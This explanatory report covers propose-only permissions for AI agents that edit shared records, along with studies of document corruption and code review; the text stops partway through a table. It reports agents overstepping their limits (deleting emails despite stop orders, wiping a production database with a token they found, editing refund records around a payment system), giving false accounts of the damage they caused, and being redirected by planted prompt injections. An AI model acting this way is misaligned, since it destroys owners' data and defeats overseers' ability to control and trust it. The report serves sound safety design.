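# Propose-only permissions for AI agents that maintain shared records

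## What does it mean for an agent to propose a change instead of making it?

A propose-only permission lets an AI agent draft a change to a record, but someone else decides whether to accept it. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by calling tools, such as functions that search a database, edit a file or send a message. Companies and volunteer projects now use agents to maintain shared records, which are stores of information that many people or programs read and rely on, such as wikis, codebases, accounting ledgers and company knowledge bases. Some groups also maintain a belief document, which states what the group believes, ideally with reasons and degrees of confidence.

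A propose-only agent can submit only proposals, which are drafted changes that stay outside the live record until another party accepts them. That party is usually a person but can be a second program. An agent with direct write can change the live record without prior approval. Open-source software projects have used this arrangement since before AI agents existed, distinguishing contributors, who may send in changes, from committers, who may alter the code.

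### One edit, from draft to revert

Suppose a furniture company's sales staff and customer-service chatbot both consult a knowledge base that lists a standing desk at €349. An agent responsible for keeping entries current reads the supplier's new price list, finds the desk at €379, and calls a tool to submit a proposal. The proposal specifies the entry, the field and the new value, and includes a one-line explanation.

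What happens next depends on the software. *HITL Proposals* (HITL stands for "human in the loop") describes one version in detail for Pimcore, a platform companies use to manage product data and web content. The server checks the draft in a dry run that writes nothing, stores it, and returns only an identifier to the model, so the model never has to copy the values out again. Pimcore designed it this way because language models can drop fields or make up data when they reproduce long structures. The server later writes the stored draft, so the database receives the same text the reviewer saw.

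The reviewer opens a comparison view, which programmers call a diff, with the current value (€349) on the left and the proposed value (€379) on the right. The diff shows what would change, but not whether the change is correct. To check that, the reviewer has to open the price list and see whether €379 is the price of this desk in this country, and whether it includes tax. A reviewer may skip this step because the proposal looks finished. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The reviewer can then approve the proposal, reject it, or send it back with a comment, in which case the agent drafts a new one.

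After approval, the server runs two more checks before changing anything. It confirms that the user still has permission to edit the entry, and it compares the entry's modification date with the date stored with the draft. If a colleague has since set the price to €389, the dates differ, and the approval does not silently overwrite the colleague's figure.

A week later, someone notices that the price list was for another country. A member of staff reverts the edit, which restores the earlier version of the record. Cloudflare's tutorial on building this kind of agent, *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, pairs the function that saves a document with one that deletes it, so that a user can undo even an approved save. Reverting repairs only the record, though, and customers still have the quotes that sales staff sent them at €379.

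Safin and Balta (2026) say in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and how hard it is to roll back, not on who authorised it. They use the term "write staging" for the technique in the desk example, in which a propose step creates a provisional record and a commit step makes it authoritative. Until the commit, discarding the draft leaves the real record unchanged.

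### The range of permissions

Propose-only is near the cautious end of the range of permissions an agent can have. These permissions differ mainly in what happens when no reviewer acts.

| Permission | When the agent's change reaches readers | If no reviewer acts |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Never | There is no change to review |
| Propose-only | After another party accepts it | The change stays out |
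| Write after a waiting period | When the period ends without an objection | The change goes live |
| Direct write with later review | At once | The change stays live |
| Direct write with no review | At once | The change stays live |

Software projects have names for the middle three. The *ASF Glossary*, published by the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit behind many open-source projects, defines review-then-commit as a policy under which every change needs approval before it enters the code. Approval requires at least three binding votes in favour and no veto. Under lazy consensus, a developer announces a change and makes it if nobody objects within a set period, such as three days. Under commit-then-review, developers make changes at will, but a colleague may veto a change afterwards, which forces its removal. Apache recommends this policy for rapid prototyping but acknowledges that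 it may let more bugs through.

In review-then-commit, someone checks a change before readers see it, while in commit-then-review the change is already live when it is checked. A waiting period gives reviewers time to check a change before it goes live, but doesn't guarantee that they will. If reviewers fall behind, a propose-only queue grows and the record goes stale. With a waiting period, the unreviewed changes go live instead.

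Engineers were grading levels of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. A recent successor, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), sorts agents by the user's role, from an operator who directs every step to an observer who can only watch and switch the agent off. The approver, one step before the observer, is closest to a reviewer of proposals.

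Those scales describe an agent as a whole, but a permission applies to a particular agent and a particular record. Safin and Balta note that the same model can have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another. Pimcore divides permissions further by type of content, so an administrator could let an agent tag images directly but only propose changes to products.

### How software holds an agent to proposing

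The simplest way to restrict an agent to proposing changes is to give it a tool for proposing them and no tool for making them. Pimcore's software puts the tool for proposing an update to a data object in one group and the tool for making the update in another, so an agent with access to only the first group "can only propose". The administrator sets this limit by assigning the groups, so it holds regardless of the prompt.

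Such a limit works only if the tools are grouped correctly. Pimcore used to keep its tool for creating data objects without approval in the group that now holds the proposal tools, so an agent with access to that group could add entries that nobody had reviewed. The company has since moved the tool to the direct-write group, and it warns customers that older agents may lose an ability they relied on.

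In a codebase, a branch is a parallel version of the code that someone can edit without changing the main one. A pull request is a proposal to bring a branch's changes into another branch, usually the main one, and accepting it is called merging. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an owner can protect the main branch so that collaborators can change it only through a pull request with a required number of approvals. GitHub's *About protected branches* also describes an option that cancels an approval when the proposed changes differ from the ones the reviewer saw. Without it, a contributor could get approval for a harmless edit and then add something else.

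GitHub uses the same mechanism for its own coding agent. According to GitHub, the Copilot cloud agent can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge a pull request. A team that dislikes the result can close the pull request or, as Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* notes, revert the commits if someone has already merged them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count. This is segregation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not approve it.

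Whether an agent can only propose changes also depends on its credential, the key or token that a program presents to prove what it may do. By default, GitHub's branch protections do not apply to administrators, so an agent using an administrator's token could write directly to a protected branch unless the owner has turned on the setting that extends the rules to administrators. An agent with a propose tool for the knowledge base might also bypass it by using a command line that reaches the underlying database, or by handing the job to a second agent with wider permissions.

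A propose-only permission differs from telling the agent, in its prompt, to propose and wait. The agent-building framework Agno offers a "propose mode" for a store of lessons that agents share across users. Agno's *Learned Knowledge* states that the mode consists of instructions in the system prompt. The tool that saves a lesson stays available, and the agent "isn't blocked from saving" if no confirmation comes.

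In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had told it to suggest which emails it would archive or delete and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. In the posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to fit the model's limited working space. The instruction was lost in the process, and the agent kept deleting mail through three orders to stop. An agent without a delete tool could not have deleted the mail, even after losing the instruction.

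Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared telling models which tools they may use with enforcing the limit. The experiment gave three language models 200 tasks in which the most obviously useful tool was one they weren't authorised to use. With no guidance, the models picked a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5 per cent of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and ruled out all others, the figure fell to 4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a filter removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list, the figure was necessarily zero for all three. These were small or older models, and the test forced them to choose a tool every time, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

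Newer models also overstep. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and agent software in 6,864 trials. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the trials, and that even the best combination did so in 10.5 per cent of its own. The researchers built the trials around situations known to cause trouble, so 19.2 per cent is too high an estimate for everyday work. But agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent), so even an operator who trusts everyone involved has reason to remove the agent's write tool.

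### Proposals and permission prompts

Many agents stop mid-task to ask whether they may run a command, open a web page or send a message. These permission prompts resemble proposals, and much of the research on human approval of agents is about them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some kind of approval step in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. They estimate that one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts.

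Reviewing a proposed change requires a different judgement from answering a permission prompt. A user answering a permission prompt decides whether an action is safe and serves the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through 18 scripted actions in an imagined day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond the day's stated goals, and participants could recognise them by comparing each action with those goals. Someone reviewing the proposed change to the desk price can't find an error by checking it against the agent's instructions, because the edit is exactly what the company asked for and may still be wrong.

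An agent usually sits idle until someone answers its permission prompt, and the person answering is the one who wants the task done. A proposal, by contrast, can wait for days while the agent does other work, and it can go to a colleague who knows the subject and has no stake in finishing the task. Findings about people who tire of prompts may well apply to reviewers with long queues. Figures for how many bad actions people stop at a prompt are weaker evidence of how many factual errors a reviewer would find in a document.

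Some systems fall between a permission prompt and a proposal. Cloudflare's agent pauses when it tries to save a document, as it would with a permission prompt. But the software keeps the paused call for as long as necessary and can show the document's full text to whoever decides, so for the knowledge base the call amounts to a proposal.

### The four outcomes of review

A propose-only limit guarantees that somebody gets the chance to refuse a change. How much this improves the record depends on the reviewer's decisions, which can turn out in four ways.

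| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good proposal** | The record improves | False rejection: the record keeps its old error or gap |
| **Bad proposal** | The error goes live with an approval attached | The reviewer has caught the error |

The catch rate is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer stops. The false rejection rate is the share of good proposals that the reviewer turns down. The approval rate is the share of all proposals that the reviewer accepts, good and bad together. If *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then

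approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *c*).

Most systems log the approval rate automatically, but it is a poor guide to the other quantities. Suppose three reviewers each see 100 proposals, 10 of them bad, and approve 92.

| Reviewer | Good accepted | Good rejected | Bad accepted | Bad rejected | Catch rate | Bad share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 80% | 2.2% |
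| B | 86 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 40% | 6.5% |
| C | 82 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10.9% |

Reviewer C leaves the record worse than if the agent had written to it directly. Of the changes C approves, 10.9 per cent are bad, compared with 10 per cent without review, and C also keeps eight good corrections out of the record. A manager who saw only the approval rate could not tell C from A. A high approval rate also does not prove rubber-stamping, which means approving changes without an examination that could have led to rejection. If the agent is good, a careful reviewer will approve nearly everything.

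To calculate a catch rate, someone has to know which proposals were bad. Later reverts give a partial count, since they include only errors that somebody noticed. An organisation can avoid this problem with a seeded test, in which it adds known bad proposals to the queue, such as one listing a desk at €37.90, and counts how many the reviewer stops.

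## What goes wrong when agents edit shared records directly?

An agent with direct write access to a shared record can introduce small errors that nobody notices, destroy data, make changes nobody asked for, or follow instructions that someone has hidden in the material it reads. One incident can combine several of these failures. Requiring the agent to propose its changes helps only if the reviewer can see the problem, and some of these failures are much easier to see than others.

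### Small errors that build up

Suppose each edit has a 1 per cent chance of leaving an error that nobody later corrects, independently of the other edits. The probability that a record is still free of such errors after *n* edits is then 0.99^*n*, which falls to about half after 69 edits and about 13 per cent after 200. After 200 edits, the record contains two such errors on average.

Review lowers the chance that an edit adds an error to the record. If *p* is the chance that an edit contains an error and *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, that chance is about *p*(1 − *c*). If *p* is 1 per cent and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent per edit, and the record has a 67 per cent chance of being free of errors after 200 edits. If the reviewer catches only 40 per cent, the chance of an error-free record is 30 per cent.

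In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage builds up when a language model repeatedly edits the same document. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. For each domain, they collected about six real documents from the web, most no longer than a few thousand words. They wrote 5 to 10 editing tasks for each document and added related files that the tasks didn't require, because agents often have irrelevant material in front of them when they work.

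Testing an edit normally requires someone to write out the correct result. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse. For example, the model splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges those files back into one ledger in date order. A model that made no mistakes would end up with the original content, so any difference is damage. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits.

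Each domain had its own program, which scored the result by comparing its content with the original's. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 per cent of the score and the tips for 20 per cent. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect.

The researchers tested 19 models, and all of them damaged the documents. The table shows the three best models and an older one, GPT 4o, for comparison. A critical failure is a round trip in which the score drops by at least 10 points.

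| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three best models corrupted about 25 per cent of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50 per cent. Results varied widely by domain. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved the content. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met that standard in 11 of the 52 domains.

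Models completed some round trips almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These infrequent critical failures accounted for about 80 per cent of the total damage. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors into it.

These figures also suggest that the assumption that edits fail independently is too simple. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5 per cent of runs on the first round trip. If that rate had held for every document and every round trip, 49 per cent of runs would have had one by the tenth, but only 38.1 per cent did. Some documents are probably much harder than others, so errors are concentrated in those.

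Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4 finished with 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8. Its score fell to 68.3 when it had tools for reading files, writing files and running code, although these might have let it change only the necessary lines. In a longer test of 100 edits, its score dropped below 60 and was still falling.

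### How far the 25 per cent figure applies

The DELEGATE-52 tasks are more likely to damage a document than most maintenance work, because they reorganise its content and, in the main experiment, the model had to write out the whole result each time. An agent that can only submit a new price for one desk cannot garble the rest of the catalogue. The tests are closer to the work of an agent that rewrites whole wiki pages or policy documents.

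Microsoft later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Microsoft described the benchmark as a stress test of work with limited human checking between steps, and said the results do not measure a model's overall capability, its success at tasks or its value to users. It also said the tool setup was simpler than commercial systems, which can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised software. Microsoft did not withdraw the results. It put the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34 per cent over 20 edits, and below 1 per cent for Python. It gave no figures for how much the extra verification helps.

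The 25 per cent figure also comes from the models of spring 2026. GPT 5.4 dates from March of that year, and nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for newer models. Newer models would probably score higher, since OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

Later tests of other kinds still find similar damage. *DocOps* (2026), a July benchmark of agents working on office documents, reports that agents often made edits that looked plausible locally but broke something elsewhere, such as a spreadsheet formula, a validation rule or the page order. *WordInferBench* (2026), published in November, tested agents, including OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, on editing Word documents. Even when the instruction named a specific target, agents sometimes changed other text or let formatting spread to unrelated objects.

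### Can a reviewer see a silent error?

As with the desk price, a reviewer can catch a wrong value in the intended line only by checking the source. An accidental change elsewhere in the document is easier to catch because the reviewer doesn't need the source to reject it. For example, someone who asked for a new cooking time would know to reject an edit that also changes the butter from 200 g to 800 g.

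Reviewing a diff by eye works only when the diff is short. If an agent splits a ledger into ten files, the software marks almost every line as moved, and a reviewer can easily miss one altered amount. Laban and colleagues found that models did worst on tasks of this kind, such as splitting, merging and classifying, and better on local changes. The edits most likely to contain an error are thus the hardest to review by eye. For the ledger, a reviewer would do better to compare the totals before and after. A text-only diff will also miss the broken formulas and hidden sheets described in *DocOps*.

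A few critical failures cause most of the damage, so a reviewer who stopped only those would prevent most of it. They account for 86.3 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss, and without them it would have lost about 2.6 points instead of 19.1. But a severe error can look small on the screen. For example, the change from 200 to 800 alters only one digit.

### Destructive actions

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was running in the code editor Cursor, reportedly on Claude Opus 4.6, and its task involved the staging environment, a test version of the system separate from the live one.

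Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, published its own account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. Nobody had told it to delete a database. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. A deletion made through Railway's website could have been undone within 48 hours.

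The deletion also appeared to remove the backups, and Tom's Hardware reported that Railway at first seemed unable to recover anything. Railway then restored all the data. It has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface.

Railway's website already had a feature much like a proposal queue. It collects changes to a project and shows them as a diff before any take effect. The agent never encountered this feature because the token gave it another way to make changes.

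Other owners have recovered less. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and wiped it, and that backups restored only part of the data. In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's next season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that the show could not air.

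A deletion is the easiest of these failures to spot in a proposal, as long as the proposal makes clear what will be deleted. In the PocketOS case, the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A reviewer who saw only that string would have had to look up whether the volume belonged to the test system or the live one, which is what the agent got wrong. It would have been hard to approve the deletion by accident if the proposal had said "Delete the live customer database".

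### What 290 reports of damaged files show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to users' files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm to somebody, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

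The researchers found that agents had overwritten or altered files in 44 per cent of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, deleted files in 39 per cent and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17 per cent. Among the cases where a report made clear whether the owner could undo the harm, 31 per cent were easy to repair, 29 per cent took substantial effort and 40 per cent could not be fully repaired.

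The agent was an unreliable source on the damage. In 68 per cent of the cases where its reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. It acknowledged the harm in 21 per cent and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11 per cent. An agent's own summary is therefore weak evidence that an edit went well, whether the summary comes after a direct write or at the top of a proposal.

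Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes, and a report could have more than one. The model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports, the software around it to 218, and user review to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions automatically, so nobody reviewed them. In 31, the approval prompt lacked the information the user needed to judge the action. It might show a command such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. Some reports fall into both groups, so the two counts add up to more than 105.

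Most of these users had turned review off, and many of the others saw a command but not its effects, so the study is not evidence that people overlook damage they can see. It also can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions went well and were never reported. It probably misses many silent errors too, because people can't report damage they never find. In 83 per cent of the cases where the timing is known, the user noticed the harm immediately.

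YoloFS is a file system that stages all of an agent's file changes. Before committing them, the user sees a list of the files that the agent has added, altered, deleted or renamed. The agent gets a similar list after each command and can undo its own mistakes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other 3, the agents kept the harmful change because it looked like part of the job, and only the user could still reject it.

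### Actions beyond the request

In 50 of the 290 reports, the agent understood the task but did more than the user wanted. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code. The excess is usually smaller. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models programs containing a bug whose smallest possible repair was known. Many strong models fixed the bug but also added checks or rearranged nearby code. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, repaired 82.3 per cent of the programs on the first attempt. Its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7, so a correct repair does not require overediting.

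Business transaction records have the same problem. Toloka, a company that sells data and tests for AI models, reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had become more likely to read a record back after changing it, but still kept making changes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes a user's account of an agent that ran into a payment problem caused by a change in another system. The agent treated the problem as a one-off glitch and began editing refund records directly in the database, bypassing the payment system. Such edits could leave the database listing refunds that no customer had received.

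*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents also damage correct work when someone falsely tells them it is wrong. Even with a propose-only agent, a reviewer who sends back a good draft with a mistaken comment may get a worse draft in return.

A reviewer who knows the task can usually spot an unrequested change, because the diff contains lines unrelated to the task. A sixty-line diff for a fix that should take one line is suspicious, but the extra lines may be harmless or even useful, so the reviewer has to read all sixty or send the proposal back. The refund edits would be harder to judge, because each would look like an ordinary correction and nothing in the diff would show that the agent had bypassed the payment system.

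### Hidden instructions

An agent that maintains a record reads material other people wrote, such as emails, web pages, supplier documents and the record itself. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in that material for the agent to follow. Zhong and colleagues found prompt injection in 21 of their 290 reports. The results included leaked secrets and lasting access for an attacker.

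Strong models have become harder to mislead when they read planted text themselves, but many systems pass the reading to a cheaper model. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested systems in which a main agent asks a second agent, or sub-agent, to summarise a document store containing planted text. When the sub-agent was as capable as the main agent, the system went wrong in none of 180 trials in Claude Code and 1 of 180 in Codex. With a weaker sub-agent, those counts rose to 20 and 44. In the researchers' own test software, the error rate rose from 2 to 61 per cent.

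The effect also appeared in a shared issue tracker, lab notebook and policy archive. Strong models made no errors in 59 trials when they read these records directly, but 32 errors in 60 trials when they relied on a weaker sub-agent. The main agent then works from the sub-agent's summary, which may repeat the planted claim without the signs that would have made the original look suspicious.

A reviewer has much the same problem as that main agent, because the proposal shows the change but not necessarily the text that prompted it. If an agent that was meant to update a program also proposes adding a stranger's login key, the reviewer can still see that this looks wrong and refuse it. But if planted text leads an agent to replace a supplier's bank details, the diff shows one account number replaced by another, just as it would if the supplier had really changed banks. To tell the difference,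 the reviewer has to open the source and check it with the supplier.

Planted text can also spread through the record. If an agent copies it from an incoming document into a wiki page, every agent that later reads the page may encounter it. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) describes an AI worm that spreads through Word documents in roughly this way. A reviewer can stop the copying if the diff shows all the text an agent would read, including comments and text formatted to be invisible to people.

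Some harm never appears in a proposal. If planted text leads an agent to read a password and send it to a stranger, the record doesn't change, so the reviewer has nothing to check. Preventing leaks requires separate limits on what the agent can read and where it can send information.

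## Do people who review code catch bad changes?

Programmers reviewed one another's changes long before AI agents began submitting them, and GitHub keeps a public history of who commented on each pull request and when it was merged. This makes code review a good place to study whether people examine proposals at all. Measuring whether they notice faults is harder, because someone has to know where the faults are. Researchers have tested this by planting faults, but mostly in code that people wrote.

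### How many pull requests get a review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61 per cent. Of the reviewed pull requests, 59 per cent had reviews only from AI agents, 10 per cent only from people and 31 per cent from both. About 16 per cent of all the agents' pull requests therefore had a recorded review by a person.

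These figures do not show that people neglect agents' work in particular. Duma and colleagues also compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same projects.

| | Agent's pull requests | Person's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by AI (share of those reviewed) | 58% | 53% |
| Reviewed only by people (share of those reviewed) | 8% | 25% |
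| Reviewed by both (share of those reviewed) | 34% | 22% |

In these projects, agents' changes were slightly more likely to be reviewed than people's, and people took part in reviewing about the same share of both. But review by people alone was much less common for agents' changes. The protection that AI-only review gives depends on the AI reviewer. The best one tested in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) caught 64.2 per cent of the bugs that people had found only after the changes were merged.

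In projects with both human and agent authors, 29 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 74 per cent in the other projects. The project seems to matter more than whether the author is an agent, although Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Of the human comments on agents' pull requests, 26 per cent were orders to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed style check, compared with 2 per cent on people's pull requests. Most of the remaining comments fell into a category that included both detailed criticism and a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

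### What a missing record means

Someone may have read a pull request even if it has no recorded review. A maintainer can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without leaving a review. The developer who gave the agent the task may also have read the code before the agent opened the pull request.

Merge times suggest that much of this silent reading was brief, if it happened at all. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of the merged agent pull requests with no review or comment were merged within six minutes of being created. Merged requests with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. A reviewer can check a spelling correction in six minutes, but not a new payment system. Software performed some of the merges automatically, and the records do not show which.

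A recorded approval doesn't prove that a person examined the change. The reviewer may have typed "lgtm" without reading the code, and an agent working through a person's account can leave an approval that looks human.

### Merging without review has become less common

Duma and colleagues used data from an early period of coding agents, and practice has since changed. The data came from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used a version of AIDev from August 2025.

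For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected the full pull-request histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12 per cent, close to the steady figure of about 14 per cent for people's pull requests. Over roughly the same period, the median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. The longer times are consistent with more review, although a pull request can also spend hours waiting for someone to open it.

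How often agents' changes skipped human review depended on the type of change. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69 per cent of agents' test changes skipped human review, compared with 41 per cent of their refactoring changes (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25 per cent of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the share was between 8 and 14 per cent for every type. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects save their attention for the agent changes they consider risky. This is a sensible use of limited time, but skipping review of tests may be a poor choice because a test that checks the wrong thing can let later faults through.

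Agents' changes also receive less independent review. Averaged across projects, 40.1 per cent of agents' merged pull requests had only one human reviewer, the person who had invoked the agent. In 21.5 per cent of people's pull requests, the author was the only human in the discussion. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the meaning of this difference depends on whether the agent counts as the author, in which case the person who invoked it is reviewing another's work, or as a tool, in which case they are reviewing their own. GitHub treats the requester as the author when its own agent is used, so the requester's approval does not count towards the required number.

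A count of reviewed changes also doesn't show how much reviewers commented on them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. It found that the projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. The rate of comments was far lower for automated accounts.

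### What reviewers find when researchers plant a fault

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. They had planted an ordinary bug and one of two security faults in the code, and did not tell participants the study was about security.

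For 80 participants, the security fault was an SQL injection, in which a program pastes what a user types straight into a database command, so an attacker can type a command of their own. For the other 66, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one. Both programs used input without making sure it was safe, yet 65 per cent of the first group found their fault and only 21 per cent of the second did. Reviewers recognise SQL injection because it appears in textbooks and even in jokes, but they had to work out for themselves how somebody might abuse the unchecked number.

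The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen more people found the SQL injection and seven more found the unchecked number. Sixty participants (41 per cent) never found the vulnerability in their code. Lack of effort does not explain this, since 76 participants had found the ordinary bug on the first pass. Most of those who succeeded only after the warning said they had been looking for other kinds of problem. The warning helped only with vulnerabilities, as nobody who looked again found an ordinary bug they had missed.

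A second experiment tested whether it helps to tell reviewers at the start what to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a 160-line code change for registering users on a website, with two security faults. The code wrote users' unencrypted passwords into an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers split the participants into four groups and gave each different instructions.

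| Instructions | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, using a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, using a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

In a study by Braz and colleagues, participants who received a security instruction had a 54 per cent chance of finding a given fault, compared with 12 per cent for those who did not, so they were between four and five times as likely to find it. The paper reports that they were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of faults found for each one missed. The three groups with the instruction found 127 faults and missed 107, or 1.19 found per miss. This is between eight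 and nine times the 0.14 per miss in the group without it, which found 8 and missed 58.

The checklists made no significant difference, even the short one that covered only points relevant to the change. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The results still suggest that the reviewers' main problem was what they focused on. Several participants without the instruction said they had concentrated on the structure or readability of the code. The only one who found the password in the log worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about card numbers in logs.

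An instruction cannot help reviewers who do not know that a method is unsafe. Many of those who missed the use of MD5, with or without the instruction, said they lacked the knowledge or experience to recognise it.

These percentages come from volunteers who reviewed unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and every change they saw contained a fault, so the percentages do not measure how often a working team would catch bad changes. A team knows its own code better, but it also has other work to do and sees many sound changes between the bad ones. The instruction may also lead people to object to good code, which the detection rates do not measure. Still, the instruction was one sentence and a definition, and it more than doubled the detection of both faults. An organisation could do the same for other records, for example by asking the reviewer of a price change to confirm that the price applies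 to the right country.

### Which faults escape in practice

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied real reviews in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose rules require a review of every change. They searched the records of 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 and found 516 in which a reviewer had spotted a security defect. They then traced 239 defects that had escaped review back through the code's history to 374 reviews that had approved the faulty changes.

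The two groups are useful for comparing the kinds of defect in each, but not for calculating the share of defects that reviewers caught. The researchers collected the groups separately and don't know how many defects of either kind they missed, so 516 out of 890, or 58 per cent, is not a catch rate.

| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
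| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between processes running at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
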